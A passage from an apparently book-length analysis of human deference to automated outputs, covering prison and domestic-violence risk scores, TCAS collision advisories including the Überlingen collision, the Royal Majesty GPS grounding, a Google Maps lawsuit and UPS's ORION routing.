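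### A risk category that unlocks time credits

In federal prisons, a score can affect a release date without any official choosing to follow it. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Bureau of Prisons to sort prisoners into four risk levels, which the bureau does with a tool called PATTERN. PATTERN adds up points for 15 factors, including age, history of violence and time since the last disciplinary report. At each reassessment, staff press a button and the software calculates the result from prison records.

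A birthday can be enough to change a prisoner's risk level. On the scale for general reoffending by men, 6 to 39 points is low risk and 40 to 54 is medium. A man aged 26 to 29 gets 28 points for his age, but 21 once he turns 30. If he has 45 points in total at 29 and nothing else changes, he will have 38 at his first reassessment after turning 30 and move from medium to low.

The level matters because of *time credits*. The Act provides 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes or activities, so three years of participation would earn about one year of credit. In practice, the Bureau also gives credits to prisoners who are willing to take part when no programme is available. The first 365 days of credit bring forward supervised release, and any further credits bring forward a transfer to a halfway house or home confinement.

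Regardless of score, the Act excludes people convicted of certain offences, including many violent and sexual ones, and bars people under a final deportation order from using credits they have earned. For other prisoners at minimum or low risk, credits generally take effect once they equal the time left to serve. Prisoners at medium or high risk also earn credits but must petition the warden to use them.

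These petitions rarely succeed. The Bureau approved 36 of the 304 it received between February 2023 and February 2025, or 12%, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. All 36 came from prisoners at medium risk. Under the First Step Act the prisoner has to ask for an exception, whereas a parole examiner could depart from the old grid on his own initiative.

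Prisoners can also challenge the score itself, but courts may reject the challenge. One prisoner in Oregon argued that the Bureau had wrongly counted his conviction for illegally possessing a firearm as a violent crime, which prevented him from using his credits. A U.S. District Court denied his petition.

An unfavourable risk category nearly always kept prisoners from using their credits, but a low score did not guarantee an early transfer, which also depended partly on beds and paperwork. GAO found that the Bureau had applied all the relevant credits for 98% of people who could have moved to supervised release between March and December 2024. For halfway houses and home confinement, it had failed to apply all the credits for 71%, or 21,190 of 29,934 people. Prison staff mainly blamed a shortage of halfway-house beds, though head-office officials said there was no significant national backlog.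 The Bureau had also been starting the paperwork too late, and it introduced new planning dates in October 2024.

### VioGén and the Spanish police

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. In the version that The New York Times investigated in 2024, a police officer answered 35 questions after interviewing the woman and looking at other evidence. The questions covered, for example, whether the man had used a weapon, whether his threats or aggression had escalated in the last six months, and whether she had told him she intended to leave. Some answers, such as signs that he was jealous or suicidal, counted for more than others.

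The software placed each woman at one of five levels, which determined how much protection the police gave her. At the negligible and low levels she received mainly follow-up calls. At higher levels police patrolled near her home and monitored the man's movements, and the extreme level could bring 24-hour surveillance. Police also had to reassess the risk within 90 days of an attack.

Spanish police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence justifies it, but officials told the newspaper that police accept it about 95% of the time.

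In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and she told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. She obtained a restraining order, which her family and friends say he largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

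Judges can order protection regardless of the score, but they also see it. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

### What the deaths and repeat attacks show

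The New York Times found that 55 of 98 killings covered by Spanish judicial reports were of women whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system had those ratings, so this doesn't by itself show that the score was worse than useless.

| VioGén level | Share of active cases | Women killed, of 98 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 55 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17% | 43 |

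If the score had been unrelated to the risk of death, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in the first row. Women at the higher levels died at nearly four times the rate of those at the lower ones. The comparison is rough because the deaths come from reports issued between 2010 and 2022, while the caseload is from 2024. It may also understate how well the score separated the groups, since police protection probably prevented some deaths at the higher levels.

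The count still points to a serious problem, because more than half of the women in these reports had been placed at the levels where police offered the least help, and some of them might have survived with more. But it does not show how many deaths a better score would have prevented, or whether officers would have done better without one. The Interior Ministry also objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

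Partners or former partners had killed 990 women in Spain since 2007. VioGén had assessed 247 of them, including the 98, and the other 743 were never in the system. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats the figure "55 of 247", which makes the error rate look much lower than the evidence supports, because the ministry declined to disclose the scores of all 247.

Repeat attacks are much more common than killings, so they better show how the score ordinarily performs. About 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm. The score ranked the two groups correctly, but 8% is hard to call negligible. If those rates applied to the 76,000 or so women at these levels in 2024, between 6,000 and 11,000 would report being hurt again. The real number could be higher, because some victims are too afraid or ashamed to report an attack. Withholding information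 can also lower a victim's score. A woman called Luz repeatedly received a low rating because she held back information from officers, some of whom she knew. She reached the extreme level only after a specialist lawyer helped her.

In the ministry's defence, the share of cases with repeat attacks has fallen from 40% to about 15% since 2007. The system may have contributed, but a comparison over time cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in policing or reporting. The government has also refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

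In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul called VioGén 2. According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. Some victims will also receive personalized protection plans, and agencies can share information more easily. Dropping the lowest label removes some false reassurance, but it may not change much if women at the next level still receive mainly follow-up calls. Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as an attempt to give officers more room for judgment, but the article's evidence of their behavior is still the 95% acceptance rate from the old system.

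### Why judges departed and police mostly did not

The acceptance rates exaggerate the contrast between American judges and Spanish police. Many Kentucky judges would have had to change their practice to follow the default, so their low rate of compliance reflects real disagreement. VioGén's 95% acceptance rate may include much routine agreement. The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo suggests that people state their decision before they see the software's answer.

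Part of the remaining difference is probably that judges and police officers have to answer different questions. A judge passing sentence has to consider blame and punishment as well as risk, so a risk score can't determine the sentence by itself. A police officer using VioGén has to decide how likely another attack is, which is what the score estimates, so an officer who disagrees with it has to claim to be better at the same prediction.

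Judges may also feel their own standing is at stake. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' pretrial decisions, argues that scores that misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

Kentucky's judges overruled the default even though bail hearings last only minutes, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the difference. The workload of Spanish officers does make overrides harder, though. An officer who raises a woman's risk level commits colleagues to patrols they may not have time for, while a judge who refuses to release a defendant leaves the burden to the jail. In Seville about 20 new cases arrive every day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

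Secure tenure does not explain this either, because judges in both states serve eight-year terms and have to win an election in Kentucky or satisfy the legislature in Virginia. If anything, having to face voters or legislators again encouraged them to ignore recommendations for leniency. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score. But the score was only one part of a wider bail reform, so the appointment system may not explain the drop.

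A killing after a low rating is a very public mistake, so fear of blame should have pushed Spanish officers to raise scores. If they seldom raised them, they may have expected some of the blame to fall on the software. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, said the system "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. The verdict in the Escarraman case was also against the state, which gives individual officers some protection. This suggests liability shifting, but it is much weaker evidence than Albright's comparison of the same score with and without a recommendation.

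Training probably matters too. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, says that investigations used to depend on the officer's experience and that the score helps young officers who have little. An officer who joined after 2007 may never have assessed a case without it, so officers may be losing the skill to judge risk themselves. But police unions complain of a shortage of trained specialists, so many officers may never have had that skill.

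Requiring officials to explain their overrides had less effect than one might expect. Federal parole examiners mostly kept to their grid under such a requirement, but the grid reflected the parole board's own past decisions. Kentucky's legislature was trying to change what judges did, and the judges still overruled the default most of the time, since they had to give only a short explanation for each override.

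## Collision warnings in the cockpit

A judge can ignore a risk score without changing what it recommends to anyone else, but a pilot who ignores a collision warning can endanger a second aircraft, whose crew is carrying out the other half of the same manoeuvre. After a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Germany in 2002, aviation authorities made the warning binding for this reason, even when an air traffic controller says the opposite.

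### From a traffic advisory to a climb

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board computer that works independently of air traffic control. The United States made it mandatory for airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and European countries followed from 2000. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, calls such equipment ACAS.

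Every second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. The computer uses a series of replies to work out how quickly the aircraft are closing and how long until their closest approach. Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 7.1 ÷ 710 hours, or 36 seconds.

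If the vertical gap is also small, or soon will be, TCAS issues two alerts. At high altitude, the first, a *traffic advisory*, comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. The second, a *resolution advisory*, comes at about 35 seconds. It is a spoken command such as "climb, climb", with a green band on the vertical speed indicator showing the required rate. The pilot should respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the danger persists, the command may strengthen to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse direction. TCAS never commands a turn, because its bearings are too imprecise.

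When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". In a November 2002 safety letter, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, put the reduction in collision risk at 25-fold if both crews comply.

### Why one crew's disobedience can be worse than no system

Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at 36,000 feet. The controller notices late and tells A to descend, expecting B to stay level. A moment later, TCAS commands A to climb and B to descend. Assume each manoeuvre moves an aircraft 300 feet before their paths cross, the deviation needed in one incident that EUROCONTROL (2002) analysed in a bulletin to pilots. The table shows the vertical gap as they pass.

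| | B follows TCAS and descends | B stays level, as the controller expects |
|---|---|---|
| A follows TCAS and climbs | 600 feet | 300 feet |
| A follows the controller and descends | 0 feet | 300 feet |

If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the controller's instruction would have separated them by 300 feet, but that separation disappears when aircraft B obeys TCAS and aircraft A does not.

A's crew never does worse by following TCAS. The best choice for B's crew depends on what A does, and they can't reliably know that in the few seconds available. B's crew can safely follow their own advisory only if they can count on A's crew to follow theirs, so a rule that lets each crew choose protects neither.

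B would even be safer if A had a transponder but no TCAS, because B's computer could then choose whichever direction suited A's actual path. Coordination with A's TCAS restricts that choice. Training guidance reprinted in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) warns pilots of this effect.

In one encounter described in the EUROCONTROL bulletin, a Boeing 747 crew obeyed a "descend" advisory while the pilot of a smaller jet, who could see the 747 and misjudged its path, descended despite a "climb" advisory. The 747 moved 1,200 feet to avoid the smaller jet, but the two still passed only 100 feet apart vertically. In another encounter, both crews obeyed their advisories, although one had to depart from its clearance to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart.

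A pilot has reason to follow a resolution advisory even after spotting an equally good way out, because the other crew is acting on the system's solution. This argument for authority differs from the one based on accuracy, which gives a parole board reason to follow a table if it predicts better than the board's members do.

TCAS should outrank the controller because it can coordinate crews faster and has better information about altitude. Crews who all obeyed the controller would also be following a common plan, but the controller must first notice the conflict and then speak to them one at a time, while TCAS issues both commands almost simultaneously. According to the bulletin, controllers' radar typically updated every 4 to 10 seconds in steps of 100 feet and could lag a climbing or descending aircraft by as much as 500 feet, while TCAS updated every second, in steps of 25 feet for suitably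 equipped aircraft.

### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging at about 37,000 feet. They carried 677 people between them, according to Albright (2012). A controller noticed the conflict and tried to send the DC-10 down to 35,000 feet, but used the wrong flight number. The 747's crew took the instruction as theirs and began to descend. At about the same time, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

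The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and kept descending. The airline's procedures at the time gave manoeuvres based on sight precedence over a resolution advisory. The DC-10's pilot could also see the 747 but obeyed an advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending. At the last moment the DC-10 pilot stopped descending and the 747 pilot descended more steeply, passing underneath. EUROCONTROL's bulletin gives a reported gap of 10 metres, while Japanese investigators estimated 20 to 60 metres vertically and at least 105 metres horizontally.

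The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart into the cabin ceiling. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* reports that investigators attributed the incident mainly to the controller's use of the wrong flight number and the captain's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS. The controller later faced legal proceedings.

Both crews worked for the same airline, but they reached conflicting decisions because the procedure let each captain judge by eye. The investigators' final report recommended that pilots follow TCAS when a controller's instruction contradicts it, as Dawn reported. The report appeared on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision in Germany.

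### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The most detailed account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

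One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the controller was giving much of his attention to a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew, at the same altitude, reported to Zurich, and the controller did not notice the conflict. At 21:33:24 an alarm went off at the control centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff tried eleven times to telephone Zurich without success. The controller needed to send the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the required separation, but he did so a minute later.

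| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory; the copilot has left his seat | Traffic advisory; the crew has already spotted the Boeing |
| 21:34:49 | Level at 36,000 feet | The controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands "descend"; the captain complies | TCAS commands "climb" just as the crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Starting to descend | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
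| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands "increase descent"; the captain complies | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS commands "increase climb"; the crew continues down |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the system had issued a "climb" advisory. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again after the second advisory, but the crew kept descending. The controller had told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, and had gone back to handling the Airbus. His radar image updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not yet show the Boeing's descent when he turned away.

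EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed. TCAS could also reverse its commands, but only after the aircraft had swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had already developed a software change that would have triggered a reversal here, but the Boeing's crew would still have had to follow the new command.

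### What the crews had learned and what the rules allowed

The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to resolution advisories in a simulator, and their manual prohibited manoeuvres in the opposite direction to an advisory. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a classroom course and practised in an aircraft on the ground, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so they had little experience of flying with it. Even the Boeing pilots' simulator exercises had not included a controller contradicting an advisory.

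The Tupolev's manual gave conflicting guidance on TCAS. One passage described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. But another passage prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory.

International rules were no clearer. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS indications as an aid and allowed pilots to exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. A technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, and training guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. The equipment manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

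FlightGlobal concluded that both crews had followed their own countries' standard procedures. In a letter to the publication, Fischer, who headed an air navigation advisory group, argued that ICAO's rules gave the controller precedence and that the Tupolev pilots should not be blamed. He added that one could equally ask why the Boeing's crew kept descending after hearing the controller tell the Tupolev to descend.

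This defence is only partly convincing. The Tupolev's manual prohibited what its crew did, though it explained the priority badly, and the BFU named their descent, contrary to the advisory, as an immediate cause. It listed the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich as systemic causes. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls and received his advisory during the last second of the controller's message. The BFU thought it unlikely that he had understood what the message meant for him.

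### How the advisory came to outrank the controller

On 30 August 2002 ICAO wrote to its member states asking them to review their national rules and airline manuals urgently. Pilots were to follow a resolution advisory, and not manoeuvre against it, even if a controller gave conflicting instructions. Most of the letter drew on existing guidance, some of it five years old, but it brought together passages from several documents.

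ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that its council adopted a standard in March 2003 requiring airlines' operations manuals to cover collision avoidance from that November. The council also approved revised operating procedures, which stressed that pilots should follow the advisory and never manoeuvre against it. According to Aero Corner's *A Government Inspection Jet Crossed an ANA 767's Approach Path at Haneda*, pilots must now follow an advisory even when it contradicts the controller.

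Controllers had a matching rule before Überlingen. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. The controller may still tell the crew where other traffic is.

The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart during a traffic advisory. When an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The crew must still take whatever action will best avert a collision. The controller resumes responsibility after acknowledging that the crew has returned to its clearance, or is returning to it under new instructions.

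A 2001 US Federal Aviation Administration circular also said that by not responding to an advisory, the crew "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". A pilot who departs from the output is therefore more accountable than one who follows it, as one would expect under liability shifting.

These rules have a gap, because the controller's responsibility ends when the aircraft changes course, but the controller doesn't have to stop giving instructions until the pilot reports the change. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report it, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically, which ICAO was already studying.

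### How often pilots comply

Collision advisories have the clearest formal authority of any output so far, yet pilots' compliance with them has been surprisingly poor. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how pilots responded. According to *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (Drozdowski, 2020), the study covered 365 days and nine million flight hours, and counted only advisories that the aircraft's own data transmissions confirmed.

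Pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories. They flew 34% in the opposite direction, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA). In all, Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, classified 58% as flown the wrong way or not followed. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

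That improvement suggests that many of these pilots were slow rather than defiant. Radar shows an aircraft's path but not the pilot's reasons, and onboard recordings might give a different result. In a survey of pilots, the estimated share of advisories not followed was only about 11%. Fortune (2015) reported that in an earlier EUROCONTROL study, roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms.

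Pilots' compliance rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In a simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time that an advisory was active, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs. This difference also helps explain why pilots can appear less compliant than Spain's police, who accept about 95% of risk scores even though they are free to override them. Police officers also need no flying skill to accept a score, and they don't have to do it within five seconds.

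The radar study found cases in which poor responses had greatly reduced the vertical gap between aircraft, but too few to draw a statistically significant conclusion about how much danger they caused, FlightGlobal reported. Training is one likely weakness. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practise the less common advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time.

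Changing the rule also did not stop crews from following the controller instead of their advisory. In June 2011 two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally near Bern. One crew had begun to follow its advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### Automatic manoeuvres and ACAS X

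Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory, or gives the pilot precise guidance for flying it by hand. Another function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. Airbus presents both as responses to poor compliance. Automation should help most with slow or inaccurate reactions, but it may not help when a pilot distrusts the command. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with those to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may be reluctant to let a machine steer them through the altitude where they expect the other aircraft to be.

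ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, changes the advisories themselves. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) allowed it as an alternative to TCAS from 3 November 2022. In simulations, the version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with the current version of TCAS. It also produced fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Another version, ACAS Xo, has modes for situations such as parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. Both work with existing TCAS equipment, so airlines can adopt them without disrupting coordination between aircraft.

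### False alarms and the pilot's remaining discretion

The main objection to strict obedience is that some advisories are unnecessary. TCAS may issue one when an aircraft is climbing fast towards another, even though its pilot is about to level off 1,000 feet below. EUROCONTROL's answer, which FlightGlobal summarised, was to have pilots slow their climb or descent to 1,000 feet per minute or less over the last 1,000 feet, and follow any advisory that still occurred. TCAS also sometimes generated false alerts when it switched from listening for nearby aircraft to actively interrogating them, and manufacturers had to issue a correction.

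An unnecessary manoeuvre also carries some risk. In one incident in EUROCONTROL's bulletin, a propeller aircraft obeyed an advisory to descend, but the jet it was avoiding also descended, against the jet's own advisory. The propeller aircraft had to descend so far that it came into conflict with a third aircraft. It would have needed to descend much less if the jet's crew had also obeyed, so the case supports stricter compliance rather than more discretion.

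Pilots keep some discretion. Warnings about the ground or sudden wind changes take precedence over TCAS, and the BFU's proposed rule excused a crew from any manoeuvre that would endanger its own aircraft. Even then, the pilot should not do the opposite of what TCAS instructs. EUROCONTROL compared two Boeing 737s that received a "climb" instruction at their maximum certified altitude. One pilot thought the aircraft could not climb and descended towards another aircraft that was correctly descending. The other climbed only about 100 feet, but this increased the separation.

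The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than the advisory. The crews over Überlingen could see each other's lights, but at night and at high altitude they could not judge height or closing speed until the last few seconds. A pilot also cannot reliably tell a false alarm from a real one in the time available. Pilots who disregard advisories that seem unnecessary will also disregard some that are necessary, and the other crew will have no warning of it.

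## Satellite navigation on roads and at sea

Satellite navigation became nearly universal without rules like those aviation authorities wrote to put collision warnings above both the pilot's eyesight and the controller's instructions. The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver calculate its position from satellite radio signals. Ships' officers and drivers mostly remain responsible for noticing GPS errors, but they often miss them. At least one large employer has instructed its workers to follow a computer's route.

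### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. The accident injured none of the 1,509 people on board, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to a loose cable. According to its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable began to separate from the GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method does not account for the wind and currents that push a ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed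 the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

The autopilot came from a different manufacturer, whose designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions. This receiver instead sent estimates marked as invalid, but the autopilot could not read the marker and kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

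An alarm should have caught the error. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed however far the wind carried the ship, and the alarm stayed silent. If the compass showed 336° and the speed was 14 knots, both calculated positions moved 14 nautical miles along the same line each hour. Over the 33 and a half hours between the first loss of signal and the grounding, the ship drifted by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour, or 200 metres roughly every 13 minutes.

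On the last evening the officers had several chances to discover the mistake.

| Time, 10 June | What the crew saw | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | Assumed it was that buoy, though glare hid it; it was probably another one 15 miles away |
| From 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, on the side where there should have been open sea | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action |
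| 21:45 and 22:00 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report but took no action |

The officer who claimed to have seen the second buoy explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had treated the display as better evidence than his failure to see the buoy. The master required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated its error. The ship also carried Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, which showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its setting for use in port.

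Reliance on an alarm explains these failures better than lost skill does. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and he and the chief officer had spent much of that time on passenger ships built in the 1950s. The Royal Majesty was the first ship with an integrated bridge system for all four officers, and they knew how to navigate without one. But the GPS had been reliable for more than three years, and earlier faults had usually set off the alarm, so the officers had come to depend on this backup as their main check. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

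The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs, the cruise line's inadequate training, and flaws in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. It said the strange lights and the missing buoy "should have taken precedence over the automation display". This is the reverse of the rule for collision warnings. The difference makes sense, because a pilot has about five seconds to respond, while the second officer had nearly two hours between the first strange light and the grounding, and no second crew was relying on him to follow the display.

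### How electronic charts became compulsory

Regulators later required ships to carry more of this technology. In the 1990s the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted performance standards for electronic chart displays, which show a ship's position in real time on a digital chart. In 2000 it revised the international convention on safety at sea so that ships could use these displays to meet the long-standing requirement to carry charts.

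The IMO made electronic chart displays mandatory in *Resolution MSC.282(86)*, adopted on 5 June 2009. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2011. According to the IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*, they cover new passenger ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and new cargo ships of at least 3,000 on international voyages, with start dates that depend on the build date. Existing ships above certain sizes had to install the displays in stages. The IMO justified the change with formal safety assessments and years of experience on ships that had installed the displays voluntarily.

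The regulation gives formal authority to the equipment rather than to its output. A ship has to carry the display and may plan its route on it, but the officer must still judge whether the position shown is right. Keeping paper charts would not have solved this problem, since the Royal Majesty's officers had a paper chart and plotted GPS positions on it. An officer can catch an error only by comparing the display with something that doesn't depend on the same signal, such as a depth reading or a landmark.

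### When a map leads to a collapsed bridge

A driver in an unfamiliar place may have nothing to check the route against. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in the dark and rain from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps directed him over a collapsed bridge. His car went off the edge into a creek and he drowned. Fortune (2023) reports that the family sued Google for negligence a year later.

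The family's case relies heavily on Google's prior knowledge of the missing bridge. In September 2020 another Hickory resident used the map's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was sending drivers over the bridge. Schoenbaum of the Associated Press reports that Google confirmed in an email that November that it had received the report and was reviewing the change. The lawsuit alleges that Google did nothing further. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that it aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

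The family also sued the owners of the land, claiming there were no signs or barriers at the edge. The state highway patrol said vandalism had led to the removal of the barriers, according to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*.

The lawsuit is based on the argument that a company that invites error reports has to act on one that describes a deadly hazard. It doesn't need to show that a map provider is responsible for every wrong route. Google could reasonably say that it must check such reports, because some will be mistaken or malicious and deleting a usable road also causes harm, but two years is a long time to spend checking a report about one bridge.

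People who follow a navigation device into danger are usually told they should have watched the road. That criticism is fair for the Royal Majesty's second officer, who ignored a series of warnings. It is much weaker for Paxson if, as the family says, nothing at the site warned him that the bridge was gone. In that case, those who controlled the map and the land were best able to prevent the accident.

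### A route as a work order

Delivery drivers at UPS, the American parcel company, have less freedom than Paxson, who could choose another way home. Until the 2010s an engineer planned a base route for each area, and UPS taught drivers to adjust it using their own judgment. The company then introduced ORION, software that decides the order in which a driver visits the day's 140 to 160 customers. According to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), an account by the company's own staff, drivers take two training rides before they are "required to follow the optimized routes". UPS expected all 55,000 of its US drivers to be using the system by the end of 2016.

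ORION looks for the route with the lowest total cost. It adds up the cost of travel and waiting, then adds penalties for late deliveries and for visiting customers much earlier or later in the sequence than usual. Suppose a shop is normally between the third and tenth stop. One route costs $200 and reaches the shop eighth. Another costs $194 but reaches it fourteenth, four places after the usual range. If the penalty is $2 a place, the second route totals $202, so ORION chooses the first. These figures are invented, but the trade-off comes from the published formula.

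UPS added the penalties for unusual sequences after its testers concluded that drivers could not use the routes an early version produced. Those routes looked efficient but changed unpredictably from day to day, put off business deliveries until late in the day and relied on inaccurate maps. The later version started from the base route that drivers already knew, and it did so well in a 2007 demonstration that a vice president asked whether "we have been telling our drivers to do the wrong thing" for years.

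UPS has a good argument for discouraging drivers from changing the route. ORION may send a driver past three houses with parcels to deliver because stopping there would cause a more expensive delay later. The driver sees the missed stops but not the later saving. Small differences also add up. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, cutting one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year. By December 2015 the system had saved $320 million, against an estimated $295 million to develop and deploy it fully.

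Many employees doubted that an algorithm could improve on decades of driver experience. BSR's case study of the project, *Looking Under the Hood*, says the most important part of persuading them was changing how drivers and managers measured success. Jack Levis, the UPS director who championed the system, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that UPS judges drivers by whether they override the system and whether they follow its solution, rather than by how much money they save, because drivers can control those two things.

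Workers gave a harsher account of the same measures in *Meet ORION* (2014), by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group within the drivers' union. Drivers could depart from the prescribed sequence, called the "trace", but the company wanted them to follow it 85% of the time. According to TDU, managers called drivers into the office and harassed them if they fell short or drove more miles than ORION had projected. If the measure counts stops, a driver with 150 stops could make about 22 out of order and still meet the target.

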